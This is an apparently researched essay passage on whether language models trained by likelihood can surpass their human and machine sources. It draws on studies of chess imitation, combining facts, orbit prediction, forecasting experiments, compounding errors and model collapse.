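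Maia-3's formula accepts a rating of 4000, but nobody in the training data has such a rating, so training never compared the network's output at that setting with real moves. The network's input changes linearly with the rating, but playing strength need not keep rising with it. Without search, Allie could not match its strongest sources at their own rating, which gives little reason to expect that entering a higher one would make it stronger than them. To imitate a player who has never existed, a model would have to construct that player's moves from what it learned from other players.

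### Answers that need two sources

Selection requires at least one source to have the answer. Combination, which Abreu and colleagues call skill generalization, applies to questions that no source can answer alone. Suppose one person knows who wrote a film and another knows which award that writer won. Neither can say which award the film's writer won, but a model trained on text from both has the two facts it needs.

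There is some evidence that real models combine knowledge across languages. Cunningham notes that GPT-3 was fairly good at answering questions in Catalan, although Catalan made up only 0.02% of its training text. He infers that it could answer some questions whose answers no Catalan speaker knows, presumably because it had learned the answers from text in other languages. This is plausible, but nobody can check what every Catalan speaker knows.

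Abreu and colleagues ran a cleaner test by using invented facts. They gave each simulated source a single cluster of facts, all true within the invented world, and fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 6 million paragraphs by these sources. They also trained it on up to 80,000 two-step facts, such as the award won by the writer of a particular film, where one source knew both steps. They then asked the model for two-step facts where a different source knew each step. The model had to answer directly, without first naming the person or thing that linked the steps.

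The model got 34% of these right, even though it knew the single facts almost perfectly. Always giving the most common answer of the right type, such as the award that appears most often in the data, would have scored 20%. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-step training examples, reaching 34% with all 80,000. Writing the paragraphs of single facts in more varied language raised accuracy to 37%, but varying the wording of the two-step examples made no difference. Preliminary experiments suggested that a larger model would help only a little.

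Accuracy rose above 60% when the model could write down the linking entity before answering. Abreu and colleagues observe that this turns combining knowledge back into selecting the right source, because some source has the answer to each step. Long chains of reasoning may let models combine knowledge in the same way, as long as somebody could have taken each step.

### Why a model would learn to combine facts

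A model could memorise every two-step training example separately and reach the same low loss on them as a model that learned to combine what different sources know. Abreu and colleagues' explanation for why a model might learn to combine instead is simplicity bias, a tendency of training to settle on the simplest solution that fits the data.

They compare two idealised solutions. One stores each two-step example as an entry in a table, so D examples need D entries. The other stores the F single facts and looks them up twice, once for each step, at a fixed extra cost κ for chaining the lookups. Combination is the simpler solution when

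D > F + κ

Two-step facts can outnumber single ones. If ten facts lead to a screenwriter (ten films, say) and ten lead away (awards, birthplace and so on), they make 100 two-step facts. But a two-step fact can appear as a training example only if one source has both parts. If two sources split the facts evenly, each has five in each direction and can supply 25 pairs, or 50 between them. Ten sources, with one fact each in each direction, could supply only ten. So as sources become more specialized, more questions require combining facts from different sources, and a model has fewer examples from which to learn how.

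The experiment suggests that real networks follow this argument only loosely. It had about 54,500 single facts and 80,000 two-step examples, so combining facts was the simpler solution unless κ exceeded 25,500. The network had to learn the single facts anyway to predict the paragraphs, yet it got most of the new combinations wrong. One plausible reason is that a network answering in a single pass works through its layers in order, and may find the linking entity only after passing the layers that could have looked up the second fact.

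### Familiar pieces on unfamiliar boards

Chess can be used to test a different kind of combination, where a model has learned every part of a problem but has never seen the parts arranged that way. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter network on more than 500 million positions, each labelled with the best move according to the chess engine Stockfish. The training data excluded all positions in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. They then tested the network on such positions and on stranger ones.

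| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Puzzles of the familiar kind | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with sets of pieces absent from training | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Other positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Boards with 2–4 white rooks and 3–15 white knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

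The network's knowledge of the rules declined much less than its ability to choose good moves. A knight moves the same way on every board, so what a network learns about how knights move carries over to new positions, but whether a knight move is good depends on everything else on the board. The figure for shuffled starting positions exaggerates the decline, though, because an opening position has many good moves and the network can easily choose a different one from Stockfish.

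Results from complete games also varied with how far the rules had changed. On Lichess, the network reached a rating of 1550 at ordinary chess and 1571 at Chess960, which shuffles the starting position. Against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it placed third out of six at ordinary chess and fifth at Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suspect that people also rely on memorised openings and so lose about as much strength at Chess960 as the network does, while Stockfish searches for good moves from any position. In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, the network outranked only 8.4% of players on Lichess. It still won 76 of its 250 games as Black against weakened engines, though it had never seen a game that could be won only by capturing every opposing piece.

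High scores on familiar puzzles are weak evidence of this kind of flexibility. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained KinGPT, a 25-million-parameter model, only on chess positions and their best moves. On puzzles that end in checkmate within three moves, it found the right move in 84.6% of positions. ChessGPT, a language model more than a hundred times larger that had trained on chess games, commentary and websites, found it in 27.9%. A version of KinGPT trained on positions from Stockfish's games, in the same format, found the right move in only 2.2% and often failed to produce a legal one.

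Tang concludes that pattern-matching largely explains the impressive results of chess-trained language models. But the version trained on games had seen about 55,000 positions, compared with more than 13 million for the version trained only on puzzles, so it may have failed largely because it had less data. KinGPT also had to generalize somewhat to succeed, because Tang had removed the test positions from its training data. Tang's results with different prompts are stronger evidence that the models lack a firm grasp of the rules. Adding a line that gave the number of moves to checkmate raised one general language model's share of legal moves from 5.5% to 20% but lowered another's from 19.3% to 3.1%.

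### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to problems Kepler never considered. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns the law that explains them. They trained a 109-million-parameter network on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would be exact.

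A good forecast could come from many different internal methods, so Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on a few examples of a new task and checked how it filled in the rest. If the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, it should have needed very few examples to predict the force on a planet, which depends only on the masses of the planet and its star and the distance between them. Its predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that fit the predicted forces, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, including one in which the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of a mass. When they ran the same search on the predictions of a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, they recovered Newton's law all five times.

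Vafa and colleagues found a clue to what such networks learn instead in the board game Othello. They took models that had learned to predict moves and fine-tuned them to output the whole board. The boards were often wrong, but the legal moves on them frequently matched those on the real board. Training had rewarded the models for knowing which moves could come next, and they had learned enough about the board to do that.

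The paper also reports a small test of three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, without being told that the numbers were forces, and had to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor. Newton's law was certainly in the models' training data, so the poor results came from a failure to connect the law to the numbers they were given. All three models are well behind those of late 2026, and the test used only five solar systems, which is too few to support a general conclusion.

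Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace much of the orbit network's failure to its design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could not work out the force. Liu and colleagues used a simplified version of the task with ordinary numerical coordinates, and added noise to the training inputs to keep small errors from building up. Their network developed an almost exact internal record of the shape of each ellipse when given 100 past positions, and of the force when given only the last two.

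These findings come from probing the network, which is a weaker test than asking it to apply the law to a new problem. Liu and colleagues also chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's equations need no more. The network with the longer record predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise than calculating forces from two. Training for accurate prediction would therefore have favoured Kepler's method over Newton's.

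## What a predictor must know that the writers did not

The orbit network learned from planetary positions, which nobody made up. A lot of ordinary text also contains facts that its writer recorded but did not choose. The essay *The Limit of Language Models* gives timestamps, measurements, log files, databases and records of experiments as examples. A researcher writing up an experiment only has to copy down the result, but a model trained on the write-up must assign probabilities to the result before seeing it. The model's loss is lower if it does this better than the researcher could have.

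The argument that likelihood training has no ceiling at human ability rests on the idea that predicting a text can take knowledge its writer did not need. A predictor has to give a high probability to the exact text that somebody wrote, which can be far harder than an imitator's task of producing text that a person might plausibly have written. To write the line "8633 = 89 × 97", a person picks two primes and multiplies them. A model reading from left to right meets 8633 first, so it has to factorise the number to predict the rest. Similarly, a tired bookkeeper miscopies a figure without any effort, but predicting which figure, and how, would take a detailed understanding of the bookkeeper.

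On this view, the limit on what a model can learn depends on the world the text describes, not on how able its writers were. *The Limit of Language Models* concludes that predicting human text accurately enough would require a general intelligence far beyond any person's.

### What the loss rewards and what a network learns

The argument describes a perfect predictor, which nobody has. Human brains constantly predict what people are about to see and hear. Doing this perfectly would take superhuman knowledge, but rough guesses are enough. A real network has limited size, data and computing power, and training uses them where they lower the loss most.

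Learning to forecast results lowers the loss very little. Suppose an abstract has 300 tokens, and only one of them, either "increased" or "decreased", reveals the result. A model that can't predict the result gives each word 50% and has a loss of 0.693 on that token. A model that gives one word 80%, and is right 80% of the time, has an average loss of 0.500. Averaged over all 300 tokens, the difference is 0.0006 per token. Learning the field's vocabulary and abbreviations probably helps much more, so a network will tend to learn those first. Forecasting matters relatively more after the network has made the easier gains.

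Some of the information a perfect predictor would need isn't available. The bookkeeper's random slips, for example, are part of the entropy of the data. The easiest way to predict a systematic mistake is often to repeat it, as GPT-4 did when it listed the characteristics of Virgos. *The Limit of Language Models* concedes that models may never reach the theoretical limit in practice, and that human text may be consistent with more than one possible world. The orbit network predicted positions almost perfectly without learning the law of gravity in a form it could use elsewhere. The argument therefore removes one reason to expect a ceiling, but only measurement can show how far real models get.

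### People and models at the same game

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) makes the most direct comparison. Sixty people, all staff or advisers of the researchers' lab or members of a Facebook group, read passages from web pages, guessing each token before they saw it. They averaged 29% correct. GPT-3 got 56% on the same dataset, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. Seven people each made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, but practice made little difference and they scored between 26 and 32%.

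The game was somewhat unfair to people, because many tokens are fragments of words or punctuation. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole words, the gap shrank considerably. They could not tell how much of this was due to excluding fragments and punctuation, since this also removed many rare names, which models know better than people do.

Guessing the likeliest token is also not quite what models are trained to do, but nobody can write down probabilities for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. So in a second game, 54 people saw two candidates for the next token, the real one and a decoy sampled from GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. They chose one of 11 probabilities, from 1% to 99%, that a given candidate was real. These answers yield ratios between probabilities, and the ratios are enough to recover the probabilities themselves:

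h(y|c) = 1 / Σₓ (h(x|c) / h(y|c))

Here h(y|c) is the probability a person gives to token y after text c, and x ranges over the vocabulary. Asking about every x would take 50,000 questions per token. The researchers asked about only a few, sampled from GPT-2, and weighted the answers to correct for how often GPT-2 proposes each token.

When a language model chooses the decoys, a player's best answer can hide how much more likely they think one token is than the other. Suppose a player thinks that "the" has a probability of 20% and "its" 1%, and believes that GPT-2 gives them the same probabilities. The chance that "the" is real and "its" is the decoy is 0.20 × 0.01, and the chance of the reverse is 0.01 × 0.20, so the player's best answer is a 50% chance that "the" is real. To fix this, the researchers multiplied the score in each round by GPT-2's probability for the real token. Rounds in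 which "the" is real then count twenty times as much as rounds in which "its" is real, and the best answer becomes 95%, which matches the player's ratio of 20 to 1.

People also did worse than GPT-2 small on this measure, but this result is less secure than the first. Some players found the scoring hard to understand, and people are generally poor at giving probabilities that match how often they turn out to be right. Their high estimated perplexity may partly come from difficulty reporting what they expected. Shlegeris and colleagues concluded that they had no good way to measure human perplexity precisely, but had reasonable evidence that it is high.

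So GPT-2 was better than people at predicting text but much worse at writing it. A writer needs one sensible continuation, but a predictor has to weigh all of them, including ones that differ only in details that don't affect whether the text makes sense. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that the models may have predicted better because they store more general knowledge than people do, and that a good next-token predictor may still plan badly. Models passed people at prediction early, but that did not make them better than people at much else.

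### Forecasting the results of experiments

Predicting the results of new research is a better test of whether models learn things that the writers did not know. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) used 200 abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. For each one, neuroscientists wrote a second version with a different result, for example by changing a decrease to an increase. The researchers counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice, so the model did not have to answer a question.

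The 15 models averaged 81.4% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The 171 human experts averaged 63.4%, or 66.2% counting only answers from the 20% who reported the most expertise on each item. Models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as larger ones. The models did much worse when they were given only the sentences that differed, so they were using the background and methods too. Different items were difficult for the models and the experts. The correlation in item difficulty was only 0.15 between a model and the experts, compared with 0.75 between one model and another.

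These models are now several generations old, but the result was an early sign that likelihood alone could give a model better judgement than specialists on a scientific task. It is less clear how much of that judgement was foresight. Scientists already know their result when they write an abstract, and they choose background that leads up to it. A model could pick the right version because it fits this framing better. The comparison was fair because the experts saw the same framing, but predicting the result of an experiment nobody has run is a different task.

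A follow-up, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), found a similar result with GPT-2 models trained on text in reverse order. On the same test, the model with 124 million parameters matched the experts, and the one with 774 million beat them. Training in reverse can work because the probability of a whole text is in principle the same whether it is computed from the beginning or the end. The test measures how well all the parts of an abstract fit together, and a model can learn that without reasoning from a method to its result.

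When models have to produce the prediction themselves, their advantage over people mostly disappears. On the natural science questions in *SciPredict* (2026), models were right 14 to 26% of the time and human experts about 20%. The experts were also better at judging which outcomes they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the experiments they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whether or not they judged an outcome predictable.

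### Separating foresight from recall

A model that has already seen a result can "predict" it by remembering it. Luo and colleagues checked for this by comparing each abstract's perplexity, which is low when the model predicts the text well, with how far an ordinary file-compression program could shrink it. Text that has low perplexity but compresses badly has probably been memorised. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern and the test abstracts did not. However, for models whose training data was public, papers in the data gave much the same results as papers outside it. The check therefore detects text that a model has seen many times but may miss an article seen only once. The researchers got better evidence by training a small model from scratch on neuroscience papers, leaving out preprints and the test items, and finding that it also beat the experts.

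The safest approach is to use results that did not exist or were unreleased when the model was trained. In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to rank sets of experiments by outcome, such as which of several solvents would give the most conductive battery electrolyte. A hundred tasks came from recent papers and 16 from unpublished laboratory work. On the unpublished work, 12 of the 13 agents ranked the experiments significantly better than chance, which recall cannot explain.

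The agents were far from reliable, though. The best one scored 0.478 on the published tasks, where 1 is a perfect ranking and random rankings average 0. The researchers had chosen those tasks partly for their difficulty, so the absolute score means little. A more informative result is that the agents' rankings agreed with each other (0.52) more than with the measurements (0.33). Tu and colleagues attribute this to rules of thumb that the agents share, such as assuming that an outcome keeps rising or falling as some property changes. This looks like the problem of popular mistakes again, but in experiments that nobody has written about.

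Fresh results are easier to produce in machine learning. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models propose 288 changes to programs for old data-science competitions, then ran them. The best predictor, Claude Opus 5.5, was right 82% of the time about whether a change would help or hurt. It underestimated large effects, typically predicting an improvement of about 1.2 units when the real one was two. Letting it reason for longer raised the R² between its predictions and the real effects from 0.35 to 0.49, so some of its accuracy came from reasoning on the spot rather than directly from training.

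Before crediting a forecast to understanding, we should also rule out simpler explanations, such as continuing a trend or copying a near-identical case. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) controlled for both. The study showed models the settings and first 20% of each of 682 AI training runs and asked them to predict the rest. A forecast's score is roughly the fraction by which it reduces the error of assuming that nothing changes after that point. One statistical predictor scored 0.79 when it had learned from other runs in the same series, but only 0.28 without them.

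On smooth loss curves, the strongest language model scored 0.66, barely above the 0.62 of a curve-fitting method that used no information about the experiment itself. On the noisier reward curves from reinforcement learning, the best language model scored 0.43 and the best curve-fitting method scored 0.13. About a third of that lead came from access to the experiment's description and code. No method reliably predicted that a run would fail.

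The researchers trained 72 runs themselves, half of them with a code change that took effect only after the part of training the models could see. When shown pairs of runs, one with the change and one without, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both named the better run in all 36 pairs. Picking whichever run was ahead was right 46% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol also predicted that the change would raise the loss by 0.098, close to the measured 0.116. But all 36 pairs tested the same change, freezing one part of the network early in training, under different settings and random starts. The result therefore shows that the models could predict the effect of one change, which many engineers could probably have done too.

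In the harder case that Zhao and colleagues describe, nobody has tried the design, so a forecast has to come from understanding the mechanism. These three studies from late 2026 show that models can foresee results, but they compare models with chance or with statistical methods, so they can't show that models do this better than scientists. The models had also had extensive post-training, unlike the base models that did best on the neuroscience abstracts.

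### Facts that no document states

A model could also piece together evidence scattered over many documents and so learn something the writers did not know. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Connecting the Dots* by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between known cities and five places with names like "City 50337". One of these places was Paris, but no training example identified it or included a known city within 2,000 kilometres of it. They added noise to the distances so that the model could not match them to memorised figures.

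When the researchers then asked which city a code name stood for, the model named the right one 56% of the time. It also beat a baseline on questions about the country and the local food, which require a further step. It did this without writing out any reasoning and without the distances in its prompt. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt, again without written reasoning, the model essentially failed. This suggests that it had worked out the city's identity during training.

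Another of their tests required the model to combine many pieces of weak evidence. They fine-tuned models on the results of individual coin flips, where some coins came up heads 70% of the time and others 80%. Telling these apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. Although the models' direct answers were often wrong, the researchers could correctly identify the coin from the probabilities the models gave when asked about the bias, for 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all eight versions of GPT-4.

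Treutlein and colleagues wanted to know whether developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by deleting it from the training data. Their results suggest that a model might reconstruct some of it from hints. They considered this unlikely in the models of 2024, because performance was erratic and the hidden facts were simple. The experiments also used purpose-made data, with thousands of examples that all related to a few hidden facts. The model already knew a great deal about Paris, and recognising it from distances is easier than discovering something that nobody knows.

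Later work reports other things that models infer in this way. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) discusses the hidden cities alongside findings that models can describe behaviour they were trained to show without having been given a description of it. It also cites evidence that models absorb more from sources that fit the rest of the data than from sources that the data contradicts. If that happens in ordinary training, a model could learn to rely on a minority of accurate writers without anyone labelling them as accurate.

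### Why an answer may leave out what the model predicts

A model may have a better estimate than its sources and still not give it when asked. Cunningham illustrates this with two prompts about the position of Venus. One asks where Venus will be on June 16th. The other is an unfinished record for the model to complete, "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be". Suppose the training data contains many observations with a pattern that no astronomer has noticed. The model should answer the first prompt from the human theory, because questions in the data are followed by what people believe. It should complete the second from the pattern, since records of observations state what happened. If asked directly whether there is a pattern, it can be expected to say no, as a scientist would.

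Each response is the most likely continuation of its prompt, which is all that likelihood training rewards, so neither is a malfunction or a lie. The example is hypothetical. For the real Venus, the two answers would agree because astronomers can already calculate its position very precisely.

There is better evidence for the more general claim that how much a model appears to know depends on how one asks. In the neuroscience test, base models did about three percentage points better than versions tuned for conversation. Luo and colleagues suspect that the tuning interferes with scientific inference, and warn that asking a model in words can give worse judgements than reading its probabilities. The size of the gap between the two perplexities also indicated how likely a model was to be right, whereas the models in *SciPredict* could not distinguish their good predictions from their bad ones.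 The method of asking is plausibly part of the reason for this difference, but the two tests differ in too many other ways to be sure.

The mismatch can be large within a single model. The strongest models that Zhao and colleagues tested correctly matched two finished training curves to the settings that produced them 82 to 86% of the time. When the researchers matched the curves using the same models' forecasts instead, accuracy was close to chance. The models had learned something about how the settings affect a run, but their numerical predictions reflected little of it.

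Having a model complete a record also doesn't reliably reveal its best estimate. Real records contain instrument faults and copying errors, which a good predictor will reproduce. A record dated several years in the future adds another problem, because nearly all such text in the training data is fiction or speculation. The most likely continuation is then what a novelist would write, so an unusual answer could reflect a hidden pattern or only a switch to fiction. Researchers can also train models to report what they know, but they still need an independent way to check the reports. For a pattern that nobody has noticed, that means making new observations.

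## Where likelihood training falls short of its sources

A model can predict text better than its sources can and still write worse than they do. During training, it predicts each token from the text that precedes it in the data, but when it generates text, it predicts each token from its own earlier output. After a mistake, that output may be unlike anything it was trained on.

### How small errors grow

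Robotics researchers encountered this problem long before it came up with language models. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) studied programs that learned to play a racing game by copying a person. A good driver rarely leaves the middle of the road, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of how to get back to it. A program that drifts to the edge is therefore in an unfamiliar position and more likely to make another mistake.

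Suppose that, in the situations the driver gets into, the program departs from the driver's choice with probability ε at each of T steps. A mistake at step t can spoil that step and all the later ones, T − t + 1 in total. If a spoiled step costs at most 1, the expected extra cost is at most

Σₜ ε(T − t + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2 ≤ T²ε

The possible damage therefore grows with the square of the task's length. In a 1,000-step task with a 0.0001 chance of a mistake at each step (ε = 0.0001), an average of 0.1 steps would be spoiled if each mistake affected only one step. If the first mistake put the car off the road for good, the car would be off the road for about 48 steps on average.

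A mistake can also spread without being permanent. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example from sequence prediction that works like stringing black and white beads alternately. If you choose each bead by looking only at the previous one, a single slip puts every later bead in the wrong place until you slip again. If you slip 1% of the time, about 29 of 100 beads end up wrong.

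DAgger reduces compounding errors by letting the learner act, asking the expert what they would have done in the situations it reached, adding those answers to the data and training again. The learner's extra errors then grow only in proportion to the task's length, provided the expert could recover quickly from the learner's mistakes. Likelihood training on a fixed collection of text has no such step, because the writers never see the model's drafts.

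For language models, the worry is often simply that small errors accumulate. If a model gets each token wrong with a probability of 1%, it has an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of making at least one mistake in 200 tokens. This calculation assumes that only one response is correct, but most text could continue in many acceptable ways. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* adds that such a model may still have learned a good plan, and that a program could recover the plan by checking the model's output and backtracking.

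### When length does not matter

Likelihood training can sometimes avoid the quadratic growth altogether, as Foster, Block and Misra showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024). They assume that the source always makes the same choice in the same situation, that the model uses one set of parameters for every step (as language models do), and that some setting of those parameters reproduces the source exactly. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the source's average reward then exceeds the model's by no more than

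8R ln(2N/δ) / n

Here R is the highest possible reward for the whole task, n is the number of demonstrations, and N is the number of different models that training could produce. The length of the task does not appear. If every step brings its own reward, R grows only in proportion to the length.

The older analysis counts errors at each step along the source's path, then assumes the worst after the model leaves that path. Foster and colleagues instead consider the chance that the model departs from the source at any point in the task. Both encounter the same situations until the first departure, so this chance is the same whether it is measured along the source's path or the model's. A departure lowers the total reward by at most R, and likelihood training on whole demonstrations makes departures rare.

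Human text fits these assumptions poorly, because different writers continue the same sentence differently. For a source that varies, Foster and colleagues found that the gap can shrink as slowly as one over the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving it can take four times as many. If every step brings a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length. Letting the model consult the source during training, as DAgger does, doesn't remove this growth without further assumptions. Length can also matter when no available model matches the source, depending on how one measures the mismatch.

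Foster and colleagues trained networks to imitate other networks of the same design. The imitators fell further behind on longer tasks when they had to close a series of brackets in the right order, but not in a walking simulation or an Atari game. The researchers attribute the growing gap to longer bracket sequences needing a more complex network. Writing a long argument is probably more like closing brackets than walking, because each new part depends on a growing amount of earlier text.

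### Language models drifting as they write

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) measured this drift directly by comparing a model's loss on human text with its entropy, which is the same average taken over text the model samples at temperature 1. The two are equal if the model matches the distribution of human text perfectly. Entropy above the loss means the model is less certain of what comes next in its own text than in human text, and earlier studies link this to incoherent writing.

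In one study, models with 410 million to 72 billion parameters continued Wikipedia passages, stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens. As the text went on, the loss stayed level or fell slightly on human text, but the entropy rose on the models' own text.

Larger models drifted almost as much as smaller ones when writing prose. The gap between entropy and loss scaled roughly as model size to the power −0.05 for the two kinds of prose and −0.3 for code, so making a model ten times larger shrinks the gap by about 11% for prose and by half for code.

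Cao and colleagues suggest that rare words and ideas are responsible. A model has to give some probability to things it saw only once in training, and if it happens to sample one, the text may move on to something it knows little about. Suppose that the frequency of the i-th most common item is proportional to 1/i^α. The chance of sampling an item that occurred just once among m training examples then falls as

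m^(1/α − 1)

In the prose datasets, α was close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero and a larger collection keeps bringing in new rare items. For code, α was 1.5, which gives an exponent of −0.33, near the measured value. Three datasets are too few to confirm the explanation. Newer model families also improved faster with size than older ones.

At temperature 1, a perfect copy of the sources would do as well as the average source, but a model that drifts will do worse if the text is long enough.

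Developers prevent much of the drift by lowering the temperature or by fine-tuning the model to follow instructions. In these experiments, both methods reduced the entropy but raised the loss on human text, so the models covered less of what people write. The largest instruction-tuned models ended up with too little entropy. Cao and colleagues proved that the drift can be corrected without this trade-off if one can accurately predict how uncertain the rest of a text will be. Their procedure is impractical because it would need a separate predictor for every candidate token at every position.

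### Learning from a stronger and steadier teacher

A single source that is strong and consistent leaves few scattered mistakes to average out, so an imitator can at best approach it.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, measured how close a model can get to the chess engine it imitates. They took the positions from 10 million Lichess games and had the engine, Stockfish 16, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, spending 50 milliseconds on each. A single copy of Stockfish would have needed more than 24 years to produce the resulting 15.3 billion estimates.

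They then trained networks to predict the estimates. Each network divided the scale from 0 to 100% into 128 ranges and learned to give a high probability to the range containing Stockfish's estimate and a little to neighbouring ranges. In a game, the network scored every legal move and played the one with the best expected result. Unlike Stockfish, it did not search through continuations.

| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
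|---|---|---|
| Network with 9 million parameters | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Network with 136 million parameters | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Network with 270 million parameters | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, at the setting that supplied the training data | 2711 | 99.8% |

In fast games against people on Lichess, the largest network reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. It was therefore much better than most of the people whose games supplied the positions, but it was 412 points behind the source it actually imitated. At that gap, the weaker player can expect to score about 9%. Increasing the network's size from 136 to 270 million parameters gained only 40 points.

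Part of the difference arises because the network was given little beyond the current position, while Stockfish had the whole game. But the network also had to reproduce in one pass what Stockfish worked out by searching. Without search, Allie also fell short of its strongest sources, apparently for the same reason. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that a perfect copy is not yet possible, and suggest that better network designs or training methods may help more than making networks even larger.

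### Answers that require looking ahead

People often plan before they write. A novelist may choose the murderer before writing the first chapter, but the reader sees only the chapters, in order. Likelihood training also shows the model only the finished text, in order, and *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* argues that this can prevent it from learning to plan at all.

The paper tests this on a small puzzle in which several separate paths lead outward from a central point. The model receives a shuffled list of all the links, the starting point, and a goal at the end of one path, and has to write out the route. Only the first step is difficult. To choose it correctly, the model must trace the links back from the goal or follow each path to its end. Every later step is easy, because only one link leads onward.

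When the model learns to predict the third point on the route, it already has the first two, so it can find the third by looking up a single link, without knowing where the route is going. The paper calls this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's movements. The cheat lets the model predict every point after the first, so these points no longer help it learn to trace a route. Only the first point still requires tracing the route, and a single token per puzzle gives too little guidance to learn how.

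Standard measures can make such a model look good. With five paths of five links each, a model that guesses the first point and looks up the rest predicts 84% of the points correctly when it sees the correct earlier ones. When it has to write the whole route itself, it reaches the goal only 20% of the time. Both a transformer, the design behind most language models, and a different design called Mamba failed on new puzzles of the kind they had trained on. Checking for accumulated errors would not recover a good plan from these models, because they never learned to choose the first step.

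The puzzle would be easy in reverse, since only one link leads back from each point toward the start. The paper also reported better results in some settings when models predicted several tokens without seeing the correct earlier ones. A follow-up, *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), found that this method did not work consistently, though its partial success still supports the explanation.

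It is unclear how much of this carries over to ordinary text. The puzzle contains almost no clues that might help a model learn to look ahead, whereas documents often include outlines, drafts and worked solutions. A model can also write out the route backward from the goal before it answers, if it has learned to do so in training. Ruoss and colleagues' network learned to choose moves whose value depends on events many moves later, but Stockfish had rated every move for it, which is far more guidance than a finished text provides.

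### Training on the output of earlier models

Developers are training models on more text written by other models. If each model learns only from the previous model's output, rare cases gradually disappear, which researchers call model collapse.

In a simple example, one sentence in a collection of 100 contains an unusual idiom. A model that copies the frequencies exactly writes 100 new sentences at temperature 1, and these replace the originals as training data for the next model. There is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of the new sentences contains the idiom, in which case no later model in the example can produce it. The same resampling reduces variety, measured as the chance that two randomly drawn sentences are of different kinds, by an average of 1% per generation, so only about 13% of the original variety is left after 200 generations.

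The standard reply is that nobody has to throw the original data away. If the originals stay in the collection and each generation adds another 100 sentences, the idiom cannot vanish. Each new batch also changes the growing collection less than the last one did. When the collection reaches k batches, the expected loss of variety at that step is a fraction 1/(100k²) of what remains. Over unlimited generations, the share of the original variety that survives is

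(1 − 1/(100 · 2²)) × (1 − 1/(100 · 3²)) × …

which is more than 99%.

This calculation assumes that each model samples at temperature 1. At a temperature of 0.5, a phrase that makes up 10% of the data makes up 1.2% of the first model's output. If the second model trains only on that output, the phrase makes up about 0.015% of what it writes. Keeping the original data in a growing training set slows this decline, but the phrase's share still approaches zero because the original data becomes an ever smaller part of the set. If developers keep human text at half of the training data, the share stays above 5%.

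Keeping the original data protects against random loss, but against a consistent bias its proportion also matters. Neither example involves checking the output. Developers who keep only programs that pass tests, or proofs that a checker accepts, add information the earlier model lacked, and the resulting collection can be better than the one it came from. It may still be narrower, because a test for correctness does not protect unusual solutions.

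### Imitating someone who is still learning

The failures so far concern how well a model reproduces what its sources wrote. A broader objection is that people also learn while they work, and that a model with fixed weights (the numbers that training adjusts) cannot imitate this. A mathematician's brain changes over a year of work on a problem, while a language model's weights stay the same even after it has processed a million tokens.

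Copying a finished chess engine, as Ruoss and colleagues did, is different from copying the process that made an engine strong. Suppose a program improves from beginner to a rating of 2500 by playing against itself, and a network learns to predict every move in those games. The sceptics expect the network to stop improving at about 2500, although the program would have continued to improve. The program's later skill depends on millions of changes to its weights, each building on the last, and they see no practical way to get the result without making those changes. The network would have to exceed 2500 to prove them wrong. Reaching 2500 faster than the program did would not be enough, because the network could have memorised the better moves from the games.

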